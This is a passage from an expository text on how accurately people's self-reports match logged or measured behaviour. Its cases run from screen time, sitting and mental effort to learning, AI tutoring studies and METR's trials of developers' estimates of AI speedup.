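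Phones and computers can log their own use, so researchers can check self-reports against logs instead of diaries. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) combined such comparisons in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use*. Reported use correlated .38 with logged use. Questionnaires about "problematic" use, which researchers often treat as a sign of heavy use, correlated only .25 with the logs. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of screen-time reports were within 5% of the logged time. A review described in *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* found that about as many studies showed underreporting as overreporting, so researchers can't correct for the error by adjusting all reports in one direction.

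The largest gaps between reported and logged time may be partly due to incomplete logs. *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* describes an early experiment by Junco in which 49 students reported spending 145 minutes a day on Facebook, while software on their computers logged 26. The software did not track their phone use, so the true gap was probably smaller.

Self-reports do better in some comparisons. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, an app on the phones of 495 adolescents logged an average of 1.64 hours of social media a day, and the adolescents afterwards reported 1.63. Similar averages can still hide large individual errors that cancel out. *Wired to be connected?*, a study with logs from 38 Facebook users, found that average use rose steadily with each answer category. The 16 people who chose "10–20 min" averaged 24 minutes,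 with individuals ranging from 5 to 66. Such answers can separate light users from heavy ones, but they don't reliably show how long any one person spends.

Errors like these matter most when they correlate with what a researcher wants to explain. According to the review described in *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students*, people whose reports were less accurate were also more depressed and lonely. If unhappy people tend to overestimate their phone use, a questionnaire study will link phone use to unhappiness even if they use their phones no more than happy people do. The correction for noise cannot fix this bias because it assumes that errors are independent. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* notes that studies with logged screen time typically find little or no relation to well-being, while the studies that do find one have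 mostly used self-reports.

### Sitting time

Chastin, Dontje and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic comparative validation of self-report measures of sedentary time*, had 700 older Scots wear a thigh sensor for seven days. The sensor measured the angle of the leg to distinguish sitting or lying from standing. Participants also reported their sitting time on 18 measures, which combined six ways of asking with three periods (the previous day, the previous week and a usual day).

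All 18 measures correlated only weakly with the sensor data, from .02 to .36. For the best measure, people marked on a line the proportion of the day they had spent sitting during the past week. The worst multiplied people's estimates of how many times they sat down on a usual day and how long they sat each time on average.

The size and even the direction of the error in reported sitting time depended on how the question was asked. Participants actually sat for 10.5 hours a day. When asked for a single total for the past week, they underestimated it by an average of 3.7 hours a day. When they gave separate figures for 13 activities, such as reading, eating and travelling, the sum was 4.1 hours too high. Chastin and colleagues offer correction factors that would bring the average of a similar group close to the truth, but individual errors varied widely. Answers to the single question about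 the past week ranged from about 2.5 hours too high to 9.4 hours too low, even excluding the most extreme cases.

Shortening the recall period made little difference, as with housework, but the comparison may have hidden some of the benefit. Chastin and colleagues compared every answer with the sensor's average for all seven days, so someone who correctly remembered an unusually active Tuesday would appear mistaken. Their participants were also aged about 64 to 83 and mostly without jobs, and a working day at a desk might be easier to estimate than the days they were recalling.

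Sitting time is hard to report accurately partly because people sit so often. The sensor recorded 46 separate spells a day, so people have to estimate, as they do with handwashing. Someone who multiplies the number of spells by a typical length also multiplies the errors in both figures. If she adds up the time spent on each activity instead, she may count the same hour twice when she read while listening to music.

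People report their time more accurately when something outside memory marks it. Reported television viewing covers only part of the time people spend sitting, but it was one of Chastin and colleagues' more precise measures, and they suggest this is because television has a schedule. Estimates of ordinary 35-to-45-hour work weeks agree fairly well with diaries, probably because work has contracts, shifts and colleagues who notice an absence. People have no such cues when they recall past club visits, and according to Robinson and colleagues, nearly half the members of some swimming and tennis clubs claimed more than twice as many visits in a year as the sign-in records showed.

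### Mental effort

A worker who says "that was exhausting" may be making a claim that no clock or sensor can check directly. Two people can each spend an hour on the same accounts and produce the same result, one easily and the other with great difficulty.

The most widely used questionnaire for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate six items on scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. For effort, they rate how hard they had to work to reach their level of performance. In the full version, people also see the six items in all 15 possible pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. Each item's weight is the number of times it was chosen divided by 15, and the overall score is the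 weighted average of the ratings. Many researchers skip this step and average the six ratings equally.

The overall score combines what the task demanded, how hard the person worked and how they felt about it. Frustration with bad software can raise the score even when the person isn't thinking any harder. A researcher interested in effort should examine the effort item separately and decide in advance which check fits the claim.

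One way to check effort ratings is to make the task harder. If people have to remember seven digits instead of three, their ratings should go up. This can show that ratings respond to difficulty, but people who can see that a task is harder might raise their rating for that reason alone.

Another check uses a secondary task. While driving in a simulator, for instance, a participant also presses a button whenever a tone sounds. If driving takes up more of her attention, she will respond to the tones more slowly. The delay measures how much capacity the main task uses, which is close to what people mean by mental demand. This method can also mislead, for example if she neglects the driving to concentrate on the tones.

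A disagreement between an effort rating and a performance score is not enough to show that the rating is wrong. Yeh and Wickens (1988) analysed such disagreements in *Dissociation of Performance and Subjective Measures of Workload*. A participant who tries harder to win a prize, for example, may perform better and also report more effort. Yeh and Wickens also argued that ratings depend strongly on how many things a person has to do at once, whereas performance suffers most when tasks compete for the same mental resources. Reading two texts at once is harder than reading one while listening to music, although both involve two activities.

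Researchers can check reports of effort against bodily signals, which don't depend on what people say or how well they perform. In a 1966 experiment, Kahneman and Beatty found that people's pupils widened as they took in a series of digits and narrowed as they recited them. But pupils also respond to light and excitement, and heart rate responds to movement and worry. Pupil size is harder to interpret in an office than in a laboratory because researchers have less control over the lighting.

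If all these signals measured one underlying quantity, people who scored high on one would score high on the others. Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload*. They had 150 people operate a simulated unmanned vehicle under four conditions and recorded brain activity, heart activity, blood flow, eye movements and workload ratings. The individual measures were reliable, and several responded to differences between the conditions, but the analysis found no general factor common to them. Whether the ratings appear accurate could therefore depend on which signal they are checked against.

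People's choices are a closer measure of how unpleasant effort feels. In *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) let people choose between a hard memory task for more money and an easy one for less. The amount someone gives up to avoid the hard task measures how much they dislike it. This measure cannot separate dislike of effort from fear of failing or boredom, and it is weak evidence of how hard people worked after choosing.

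A person's own rating is probably as direct a measure of felt effort as anyone has. Researchers can check whether it rises with difficulty, stays stable when nothing changes and predicts what people avoid. Comparing one person's ratings of two tasks is more reliable than comparing two people's ratings, because one person's 70 may be another's 50, much as pupils in different schools had different ideas of hard work. A rating of felt effort doesn't measure how much capacity a job takes up or how much an employee got done.

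### When the behavioural measure is the weaker one

So far, logs and sensors have mostly been more trustworthy than self-reports, but for traits such as self-control, self-reports can be more trustworthy than behavioural measures. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020) make this argument in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* They attribute the weak correlations partly to the poor reliability of many behavioural tasks, and partly to tasks and questionnaires calling for different kinds of response.

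In *Large-scale analysis of test–retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures*, Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues (2019) had 150 people repeat a large set of questionnaires and tasks after some months. A typical questionnaire score had a retest reliability of about .7, and a typical task score about .3. Earlier publications had reported higher values for tasks, around .6, but these varied widely.

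A reliability of .3 means that people who show strong self-control on a task in March may well show little in July. Such low reliability limits how strongly the task score can correlate with any other measure. Even if a questionnaire with a reliability of .7 measured the same trait as the task, the correlation between them could be no higher than √(.7 × .3), or about .46. Correcting for this noise would raise an observed correlation of .20 to about .44.

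A task can be excellent for experiments but unreliable for ranking people. In the Stroop task, participants name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed. Nearly everyone is slower when the word "red" is printed in blue, so the effect is easy to reproduce. But because nearly everyone slows by a similar amount, the effect gives little information about who has more self-control.

Subtraction makes the problem worse. The Stroop score is the difference between a person's average speed with conflicting words and with matching ones. If both averages vary equally between people, each has reliability r and they correlate c with each other, the reliability of the difference is

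(r − c) / (1 − c)

If the scores in each condition have a reliability of r = .90 and correlate at c = .80, the difference between them has a reliability of only .50. Quick people are quick in both conditions, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the real difference between people but leaves the measurement noise.

The other part of the argument would hold even if the tasks were perfectly reliable. A task typically measures how well people can concentrate for a few minutes when an experimenter asks them to, whereas on a questionnaire they report what they usually do in everyday situations, such as when they have tempting food at home or a deadline next week. Someone may be capable of great self-control but seldom use it, so a low correlation could mean that both measures are accurate but measure different things.

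A fairer comparison is which measure better predicts outcomes that matter outside the laboratory. Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019) studied the same set of measures in *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* and found that questionnaires modestly predicted outcomes such as drinking and smoking, while tasks hardly predicted them at all. But participants had reported those outcomes themselves, so the same answering habits could have influenced both the questionnaires and the outcomes. Lira and colleagues used graduation records as the outcome in their study of 15 American high schools, and found that a behavioural task predicted graduation at least as well as a questionnaire did.

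A retest reliability of .7 does not show that a questionnaire is accurate either, since answers can be consistent and wrong. Dang and colleagues' argument is a reason to check how reliable the criterion is before blaming the self-report. It is a much weaker defense of self-reports of sitting. If the sensor's weekly average had a reliability of .80, correcting for that would raise the best correlation only from .36 to .40.

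### Surveys and chat logs on AI use at work

Logs of technology use can also be accurate but measure something different from what a survey asks about. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared a national survey of American workers with chat logs from OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The survey showed respondents the ten most important tasks for their occupation, according to a government database. Respondents marked the tasks they did and those for which they regularly used AI. For the chat logs, classifiers had assigned conversations or messages to tasks from the same database. Bick and colleagues then calculated the share of all AI use in each of 332 task categories.

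| Comparison | Correlation of task shares | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and OpenAI | .11 | .40 |
| Survey and Anthropic | .34 | .57 |
| Survey and Microsoft | .10 | .35 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | .38 | .67 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | .26 | .69 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | .08 | .62 |

By the ordinary measure, the sets of logs correlate with one another hardly more strongly than they do with the survey, so they cannot all be treated as the truth. The rank correlations, which use only the order of the tasks and not the size of their shares, are all higher, because a few very large categories dominate the ordinary correlation. A single category accounts for at least half of the squared disagreement between the survey and each set of logs.

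One of these categories is "Edit written materials or documents", which accounts for 15.1% of use in the OpenAI data and 0.1% in the survey. Only 2.4% of workers have an occupation for which the database lists editing as a task. Lawyers and scientists edit too, but the database includes this under drafting legal documents or doing research. A request to improve a paragraph usually doesn't show who wrote it, so a classifier labels it as editing. Bick and colleagues think this explains much of the disagreement. With 37 broader categories, the survey's correlation with both the OpenAI and the Anthropic data rises to .54, but its correlation with the Microsoft data rises only to .21.

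A task's share of chats does not measure how likely people doing that task are to use AI, even if every chat is classified correctly. The log leaves out people who never use AI, and the number of chats about a task depends on how many people do it, what share of them use AI for it and how many chats each user needs. Suppose 1,000 people write reports, 10% of them use AI and each user needs five chats, while 100 people analyse data, 60% of them use AI and each user needs two. The log will contain 500 chats about reports and 120 about data, so reports will account for 81% of the chats even though the analysts are six times as likely to use AI.

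The companies also count chats differently. OpenAI counts each message as a chat, while the other two count a whole conversation as one. The OpenAI and Anthropic data that Bick and colleagues used leave out employer-provided accounts, whose users may do different work. Each company's data also cover only the people who chose its product.

The survey also has gaps, because it asks about at most ten tasks per worker and relies on workers to remember which of them they regularly use AI for. Question design can greatly affect reported use. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, note that about 35% to 40% of American workers have said they use AI at work, while the main survey of firms put adoption at 5% to 7%. They attribute most of this gap to measurement.

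These correlations compare categories of task across different groups of people, so none of them shows how accurately an individual worker reports using AI. In a master's thesis, *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, Voncken (2025) compared survey answers with donated chat histories, but also only at the group level. Voncken concluded that surveys give a workable idea of how much people use ChatGPT but easily miss short and technical exchanges. To measure individual errors, researchers would need to link each worker's answers to that worker's logs from every AI tool they use.

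## The feeling of having learned or understood

People who say they have improved may be misjudging their present ability, misremembering their past ability, or both. Most people keep no record of their past skill, so they tend to infer it from what they can do now and whether they think anything has changed.

### Remembering a worse start

In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), Michael Conway and Michael Ross showed how people can report an improvement that did not happen. They asked university students who had signed up for a study skills course to rate their study skills, then randomly assigned them to take the course or wait for it. After the course, both groups tried to recall their first ratings. Students who had taken the course remembered those ratings as lower than they had been, while students on the waiting list made no consistent error. Those who had taken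 the course also reported more improvement and expected better exam grades than those on the waiting list. The course had no effect on grades, yet the students who took it later remembered their grades for that term as better than they were.

Conway and Ross attribute this to people's expectation that a course will help. Someone who notices little improvement in her skills can keep believing that the course helped if she remembers her earlier skills as worse than they were.

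Grades are a crude test of study skills, and one term may be too short for better habits to affect them, so the course may have helped in ways that Conway and Ross did not measure. The students' memory errors are harder to dispute, because Conway and Ross could compare what the students remembered with their original ratings and actual grades.

### When training changes the scale

Reports of improvement can also be wrong because training changes the standard by which people judge themselves. Suppose a manager's real skill at interviewing rises from 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale during a course. She rates herself 6 beforehand, when she doesn't know what good interviewing involves, and correctly rates herself 5 afterwards, when she does. Her ratings suggest that the course made her worse.

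Psychologists call this change of standard a response shift. In 1979 George Howard and colleagues recommended correcting for it by asking people, after the training, to rate how good they were before it. Researchers now call this a then-test. The manager applies her new standard to her old self and answers 4, so her true gain is the difference between 5 and 4. In the experiment on interviewing skills that Lira and colleagues describe, this kind of retrospective rating agreed better with outside judges.

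The then-test has its own weakness, which is that it relies on memory. Write s₀ and s₁ for real skill before and after the course, a and b for the amounts by which the old and new standards inflate a rating, and m for the error of memory:

rating before = s₀ + a

rating after = s₁ + b

then-test = s₀ + b + m

Subtracting gives two estimates of the improvement:

after − before = (s₁ − s₀) + (b − a)

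after − then-test = (s₁ − s₀) − m

The first estimate is wrong if the standard has changed, and the second is wrong if the memory of the old skill has changed. If the manager believes in the course and remembers her old skill as 3, then m is −1 and the then-test gives a gain of 2 instead of 1.

A retrospective rating can be lower than the original because the person has adopted a stricter standard, revised their memory, or both, and the ratings alone cannot show which. Conway and Ross reduced this ambiguity by asking students to recall the rating they had given instead of judging their old skills afresh. A student who had forgotten the number, however, might still have worked it out using her new standard. Adding a waiting-list control group doesn't separate the two errors, since taking the course can both teach people a new standard and lead them to expect improvement. Testing people's skills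 before and after the course avoids both errors.

### Active classes and lectures

People can also misjudge what they learned an hour ago. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, compared active classes with lectures in introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the twelfth week of the semester, they randomly divided the students into two groups for two classes. One group had an active class on static equilibrium (forces on objects at rest) and then a lecture on fluids. The other had a lecture on static equilibrium and then an active class on fluids. In total, 149 students completed the study.

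Both methods used the same handouts and slides. In the lectures, the instructor solved the example problems while students listened and filled in the answers. In the active classes, students first tried the problems in small groups, and the instructor then gave the same solution. At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and took a 12-question multiple-choice test. The person who wrote the tests had seen the learning objectives but not the teaching materials.

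Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after active classes, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, an average student would move up to about the 68th percentile in test score and down to about the 29th in feeling of learning. A reader pointed out in a discussion of the study that the gain in scores was about one more correct answer out of 12.

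These are differences between the averages for two methods, so they do not mean that the students in a class who felt they had learned least had learned most. The feeling of learning was more closely related to test scores among students who already knew more physics. But a university that used student surveys to choose between the two methods would have chosen the one that taught less.

Deslauriers and colleagues think that students mistook ease for learning. A good lecture is easy to follow, whereas working on a problem makes students aware of their confusion. In an earlier experiment they describe, people watched a five-minute video of either a fluent lecturer or one who spoke unclearly and avoided eye contact. Those who watched the unclear lecturer expected to remember less, but remembered just as much. Kirk-Johnson and Fraundorf (2019), in *Perceiving effort as poor learning*, propose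 a similar explanation of how students choose study methods.

The evidence from the physics classes is less direct. Of 17 students interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed compared with the lectures. Students who agreed that "the instructor was effective at teaching" also felt that they had learned more, and once the analysis controlled for this rating, the teaching method made no further difference to how much students felt they had learned. In other interviews, students took the statement to refer mainly to clear, organised and smooth teaching. However, a student who enjoyed a class might agree with both statements, so their correlation doesn't establish that ease caused the feeling of learning.

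The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *Students learn more from active classrooms, but they think they're learning less!*, doubts that students take effort as a sign of poor learning. He finds it more plausible that struggling makes them aware of how much they don't know. On this account, students in active classes may be right about their present level and wrong only about how much they have learned. A student who has just discovered five gaps in her knowledge had those gaps and more an hour earlier, so she knows more now, but she may not feel that she does. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because solving problems both took more effort and exposed gaps.

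Nor do active classes always feel less instructive. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, used a similar design and an adapted version of the same survey with 146 medical students. Their active sessions raised both test scores and the feeling of learning:

| Effect of active teaching, in standard deviations | Test score | Feeling of learning |
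|---|---|---|
| Physics (Deslauriers and colleagues) | +0.46 | −0.56 |
| Medicine (Boedeker and colleagues) | +0.27 | +0.56 |

The medical students discussed each question for only a minute or two before hearing the answer, so they may have struggled less than the physicists. They had also worked in teams in their first year. Either difference could explain the result, but nobody varied them separately. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey result closer to the one from Harvard. In courses with a lot of group activity, 67.5% of students agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little.

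Even in the medical school, the feeling of learning was a poor guide to which students had gained. Students whose earlier grades were in the upper half scored only 0.05 standard deviations higher after the active session, a difference that could easily be due to chance, yet their feeling of learning rose by 0.48. Nearly all of the gain in test scores came from the lower half, but their feeling of learning did not rise significantly more than the upper half's.

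Deslauriers and colleagues also tried to correct the feeling by explaining it. Near the start of another course with active classes, the instructor spent 20 minutes on the evidence that fluent teaching can mislead students. At the end of the semester, over 65% of students said that their view of active learning had improved. This self-report also depends on how students remember their earlier view, and it doesn't show that they had become better at judging what they learned. Laboratory results give some reason to doubt that they had. People tend to expect that they will remember words in large print better, and *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* (2026) found that feedback did not eliminate this illusion.

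### Explaining as a test of understanding

A student who has followed a smooth lecture may feel that she understands the subject until she has to explain it to a friend. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 experiment on this effect by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. After that, they answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave themselves lower scores.

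Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. People also lower their ratings of how well they understand a political policy after trying to explain it. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* reproduced this result with a much larger sample than earlier studies.

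Writing an explanation tests a person's first rating of their understanding, because that rating predicts how well they can explain. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) made this explicit in two of the experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, where they told participants to rate how well they could describe every step of a mechanism and connect it to the next. Someone who can get no further than "the slider pushes the teeth together" learns the limits of her understanding of zippers without an examiner or an answer key. She would not have learned this from being asked "do you understand?" a second time.

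The second rating is still a self-report, and it can fall for other reasons. Meyers and colleagues note that people often give lower ratings the second time they answer a question, even if nothing has happened in between, so two of their three experiments included groups who explained nothing. The experiments had 240, 327 and 264 participants. In all three, trying to explain one thing also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood other things. After trying to explain a zipper, for example, participants said they knew less about how snow forms. Writing about zippers cannot have revealed a gap in their knowledge of snow, so part of the drop seems to be a general loss of confidence. That loss may well be justified, but it doesn't show where the gaps are.

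Another objection is that people misread the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* observes that someone who asks "how does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. A participant might rate her understanding of a can opener as 6 because she can use one, then lower it to 3 once she realises that the researchers are asking about the mechanism. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) also examined this possibility in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*. Misreading probably explains some of the drop but not all of it, since Meyers and colleagues still found a drop after defining understanding precisely before the first rating.

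Both objections concern the change in ratings, so they matter less if someone who knows the mechanism marks the explanation itself. Rebecca Lawson did something similar in *The Science of Cycology* (2006) by asking people to complete a drawing of a bicycle. Many, especially non-cyclists, drew bicycles that could not work. Some put the chain around both wheels, for example, which would stop the front wheel from steering. A drawing like that is evidence of poor understanding, whatever the person says about it afterwards.

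### What people believe after working with AI

People may also overrate their understanding because they mistake knowledge they can easily look up for their own. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that AI could strengthen this illusion. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) warns that quick, fluent answers can remove the difficulty that normally prompts people to check their work. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that the AI tutor features students rate most highly may be the ones that hinder learning.

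To test these ideas, researchers have to measure separately how well people do with AI, how well they do afterwards without it, and how well they think they have done. Good work used to be fair evidence of a person's skill. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that a beginner using AI can produce work that looks like an expert's, because part of the competence belongs to the system.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and withheld the answers, and the rest with only their books and notes. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutoring version scored 127% higher. In a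 later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutoring version did about as well as that group.

The pupils did not notice these effects. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam. Those who had used the tutoring version thought they had done better, though they had not. Both groups may have judged their learning by how well the practice went, much as the physics students may have judged theirs by how easy the lecture was to follow.

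In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2026), Fernandes and colleagues studied how people judge work they have done with AI. Participants solved 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with a chatbot's help. According to the summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, the two studies had 246 and 452 participants. In the first, people with AI scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by about four points. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately.

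People who solve such problems alone also tend to overrate their results, so an overestimate of four points does not by itself show that AI made people worse at judging themselves. However, the usual Dunning–Kruger effect, in which low scorers overestimate themselves more than high scorers, did not appear. Fernandes and colleagues tested performance with AI but not what participants could do without it afterwards, so their results concern self-assessment and do not show whether anyone learned anything.

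Kestin and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier Harvard experiment, found in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025) that physics students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active class. The students also felt more engaged and motivated. The questions about this did not measure whether they thought they had learned more, since a student can find a lesson exciting without thinking she learned much from it. Conversely, in a study of 39 students, *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes* (2016), Allen and Baughman found that an active workshop was associated with more knowledge and confidence but not with more satisfaction.

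Adults learning a skill for work may judge the effect of AI more accurately than the Turkish pupils did. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, learn an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code) by completing small tasks with it. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the group that had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The AI group had finished the tasks only slightly sooner, and the difference could have been chance.

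The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study who worked without AI found the tasks harder but reported learning more, which agrees with the quiz results. Ratings of learning cannot be converted into quiz points, so they show that the two groups differed in the right direction but not whether either group judged correctly how much it had learned. The programmers with AI could see that the assistant had written much of their code, which may have made it easier to recognise how little they had practised. Those who asked the assistant for explanations did better in the quiz than those who left the coding to it, but they chose how to use it, so they may have been more interested in learning to begin with.

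## Software developers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up

Shen and Tamkin's programmers were learning an unfamiliar library. Professional developers often use AI on software they already know, and they tend to say it makes them faster. A developer who says "AI saves me a fifth of my time" is estimating how long the same work would have taken without AI, which nobody measured. In 2025, researchers at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, checked such estimates with a randomised trial.

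### The trial of early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to). The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

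Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. After the forecasts, a simulated coin toss decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average.

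Before the work, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, this means:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
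| Forecast by 34 economists | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 62 |
| Measured result | 119 (interval 102 to 139) |

The developers thought AI had saved them 20 minutes, but it had added 19 minutes to their work. Their estimate had changed by only four minutes after weeks of using the tools. The outside experts were even further off, although Becker and colleagues had described the study to them in detail and offered to pay them for accuracy.

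The figure of 19% allows for differences in difficulty between the tasks. The simple averages differed by 34%, but by chance the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The coefficient β is the average difference in log T between tasks where AI was allowed and tasks with the same forecast where it wasn't. A β of about 0.17 means that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, because e^0.17 is about 1.19.

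The forecast F in the equation is also a self-report, and it was useful. Forecast and actual times correlated at .64 for tasks with AI and .59 for tasks without it. The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, but they were wrong about the direction of AI's effect. With about 15 tasks per person, the trial was too small to show whether the developers who claimed the largest savings lost the least time.

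### One self-report as a check on another

The trial tested developers' estimates against times that the developers also reported themselves. After each task, they wrote down how long they had worked on it, both before and after another contributor reviewed the result.

Screen recordings support the developers' logs. For tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on recording length and 24% based on the developers' reported times. Individual entries could be less accurate. When Becker and colleagues analysed how developers spent their time, they excluded tasks whose recorded and reported times differed by more than 20%.

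Logging time is easier than judging the effect of AI. A task has a beginning and an end, the computer shows the time, and the developers knew they would have to write down a figure. To judge AI's effect, they had to remember how long all the tasks with AI had taken and imagine doing the same tasks without it.

Random assignment also makes the result less sensitive to careless logging. If a developer forgets to log ten minutes of every hour, all her times shrink by the same proportion and the comparison is unaffected. Errors matter only if they differ between tasks with and without AI. A developer who believes that AI makes him faster might round down his times with AI, but this would hide a slowdown. A false slowdown would require him to overstate those times relative to his times without AI, contrary to his belief.

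Becker and colleagues did not establish why the developers misjudged the effect. The developers may have mistaken ease for speed, much as the physics students may have mistaken ease for learning. Some said that work with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. In the recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up the AI's output and another 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and doing the work by hand.

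The developers may also have considered how much they got done as well as how long it took. Some said that using AI had led them to add extras they would otherwise have skipped. The developers overall wrote 47% more code with AI, relative to the forecast length of the task, although this difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who reported adding extras slowed down less than the others, which is evidence against the extras explaining the slowdown, but this check relies on another self-report.

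A mistake in one developer's questionnaire made it look as if practice with Cursor might turn the trial's slowdown into a gain. Only one developer appeared to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and that developer was roughly 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told the researchers about the mistake and said they had used Cursor for over 100 hours. This developer had been slower with AI, and including their tasks brings the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero.

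The slowdown result is out of date, because the developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, using models that are now several generations old. Becker and colleagues also warned that AI might well save time on new projects or unfamiliar code. The developers' misjudgement is harder to dismiss as outdated, because it concerns people's ability to notice an effect on their own work. But a study of 16 people in one unusual setting cannot show how large this error is in general, or whether it is as large when AI does save time.

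### The second experiment

METR (2026) began a similar experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More developers than before refused to take part in a study that would forbid AI for half their tasks, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

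An invented example shows how much of the time saved an experiment could miss because of this. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. With AI, six would take 90 minutes each and four would take 20, saving her 38% of her time overall. If she submits only the six slower tasks, the experiment will find a saving of 10%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because it only makes a fair comparison among the tasks that developers submit. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks once they learned that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

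METR's argument relies on developers' expectations about where AI would help, and such expectations were badly wrong in the first trial. But the developers don't have to be right about the size of the savings. If they can tell which tasks AI helps with most, the missing tasks will be the ones with the largest savings, even if they exaggerate every saving. In the terms used for the four people with a new tool, their expectations must track the savings but can have level bias. METR still calls its data very weak evidence about how much the effect of AI had grown since the first trial.

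The time logs had also become less reliable. By late 2025, many developers gave a task to a coding agent and did something else while it worked, which made it unclear what counted as time spent on the task. If an agent runs for 40 minutes and the developer then spends 10 minutes checking the result, she could reasonably log 10 minutes or 50. METR considered the times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

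### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful work they produced because of it (value). The median estimate for speed was 3 times. METR asked about value in three differently worded questions, and the median estimates were between 1.4 and 2 times.

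These multiples look smaller than they are next to the percentages from the trials. If AI saves a share s of the time a task takes, the speed multiple is 1 / (1 − s), so a multiple of 3 means a saving of 67%. In early 2025, developers thought they had saved 20% of their time, a multiple of 1.25, but they had actually slowed down, to a multiple of 0.84.

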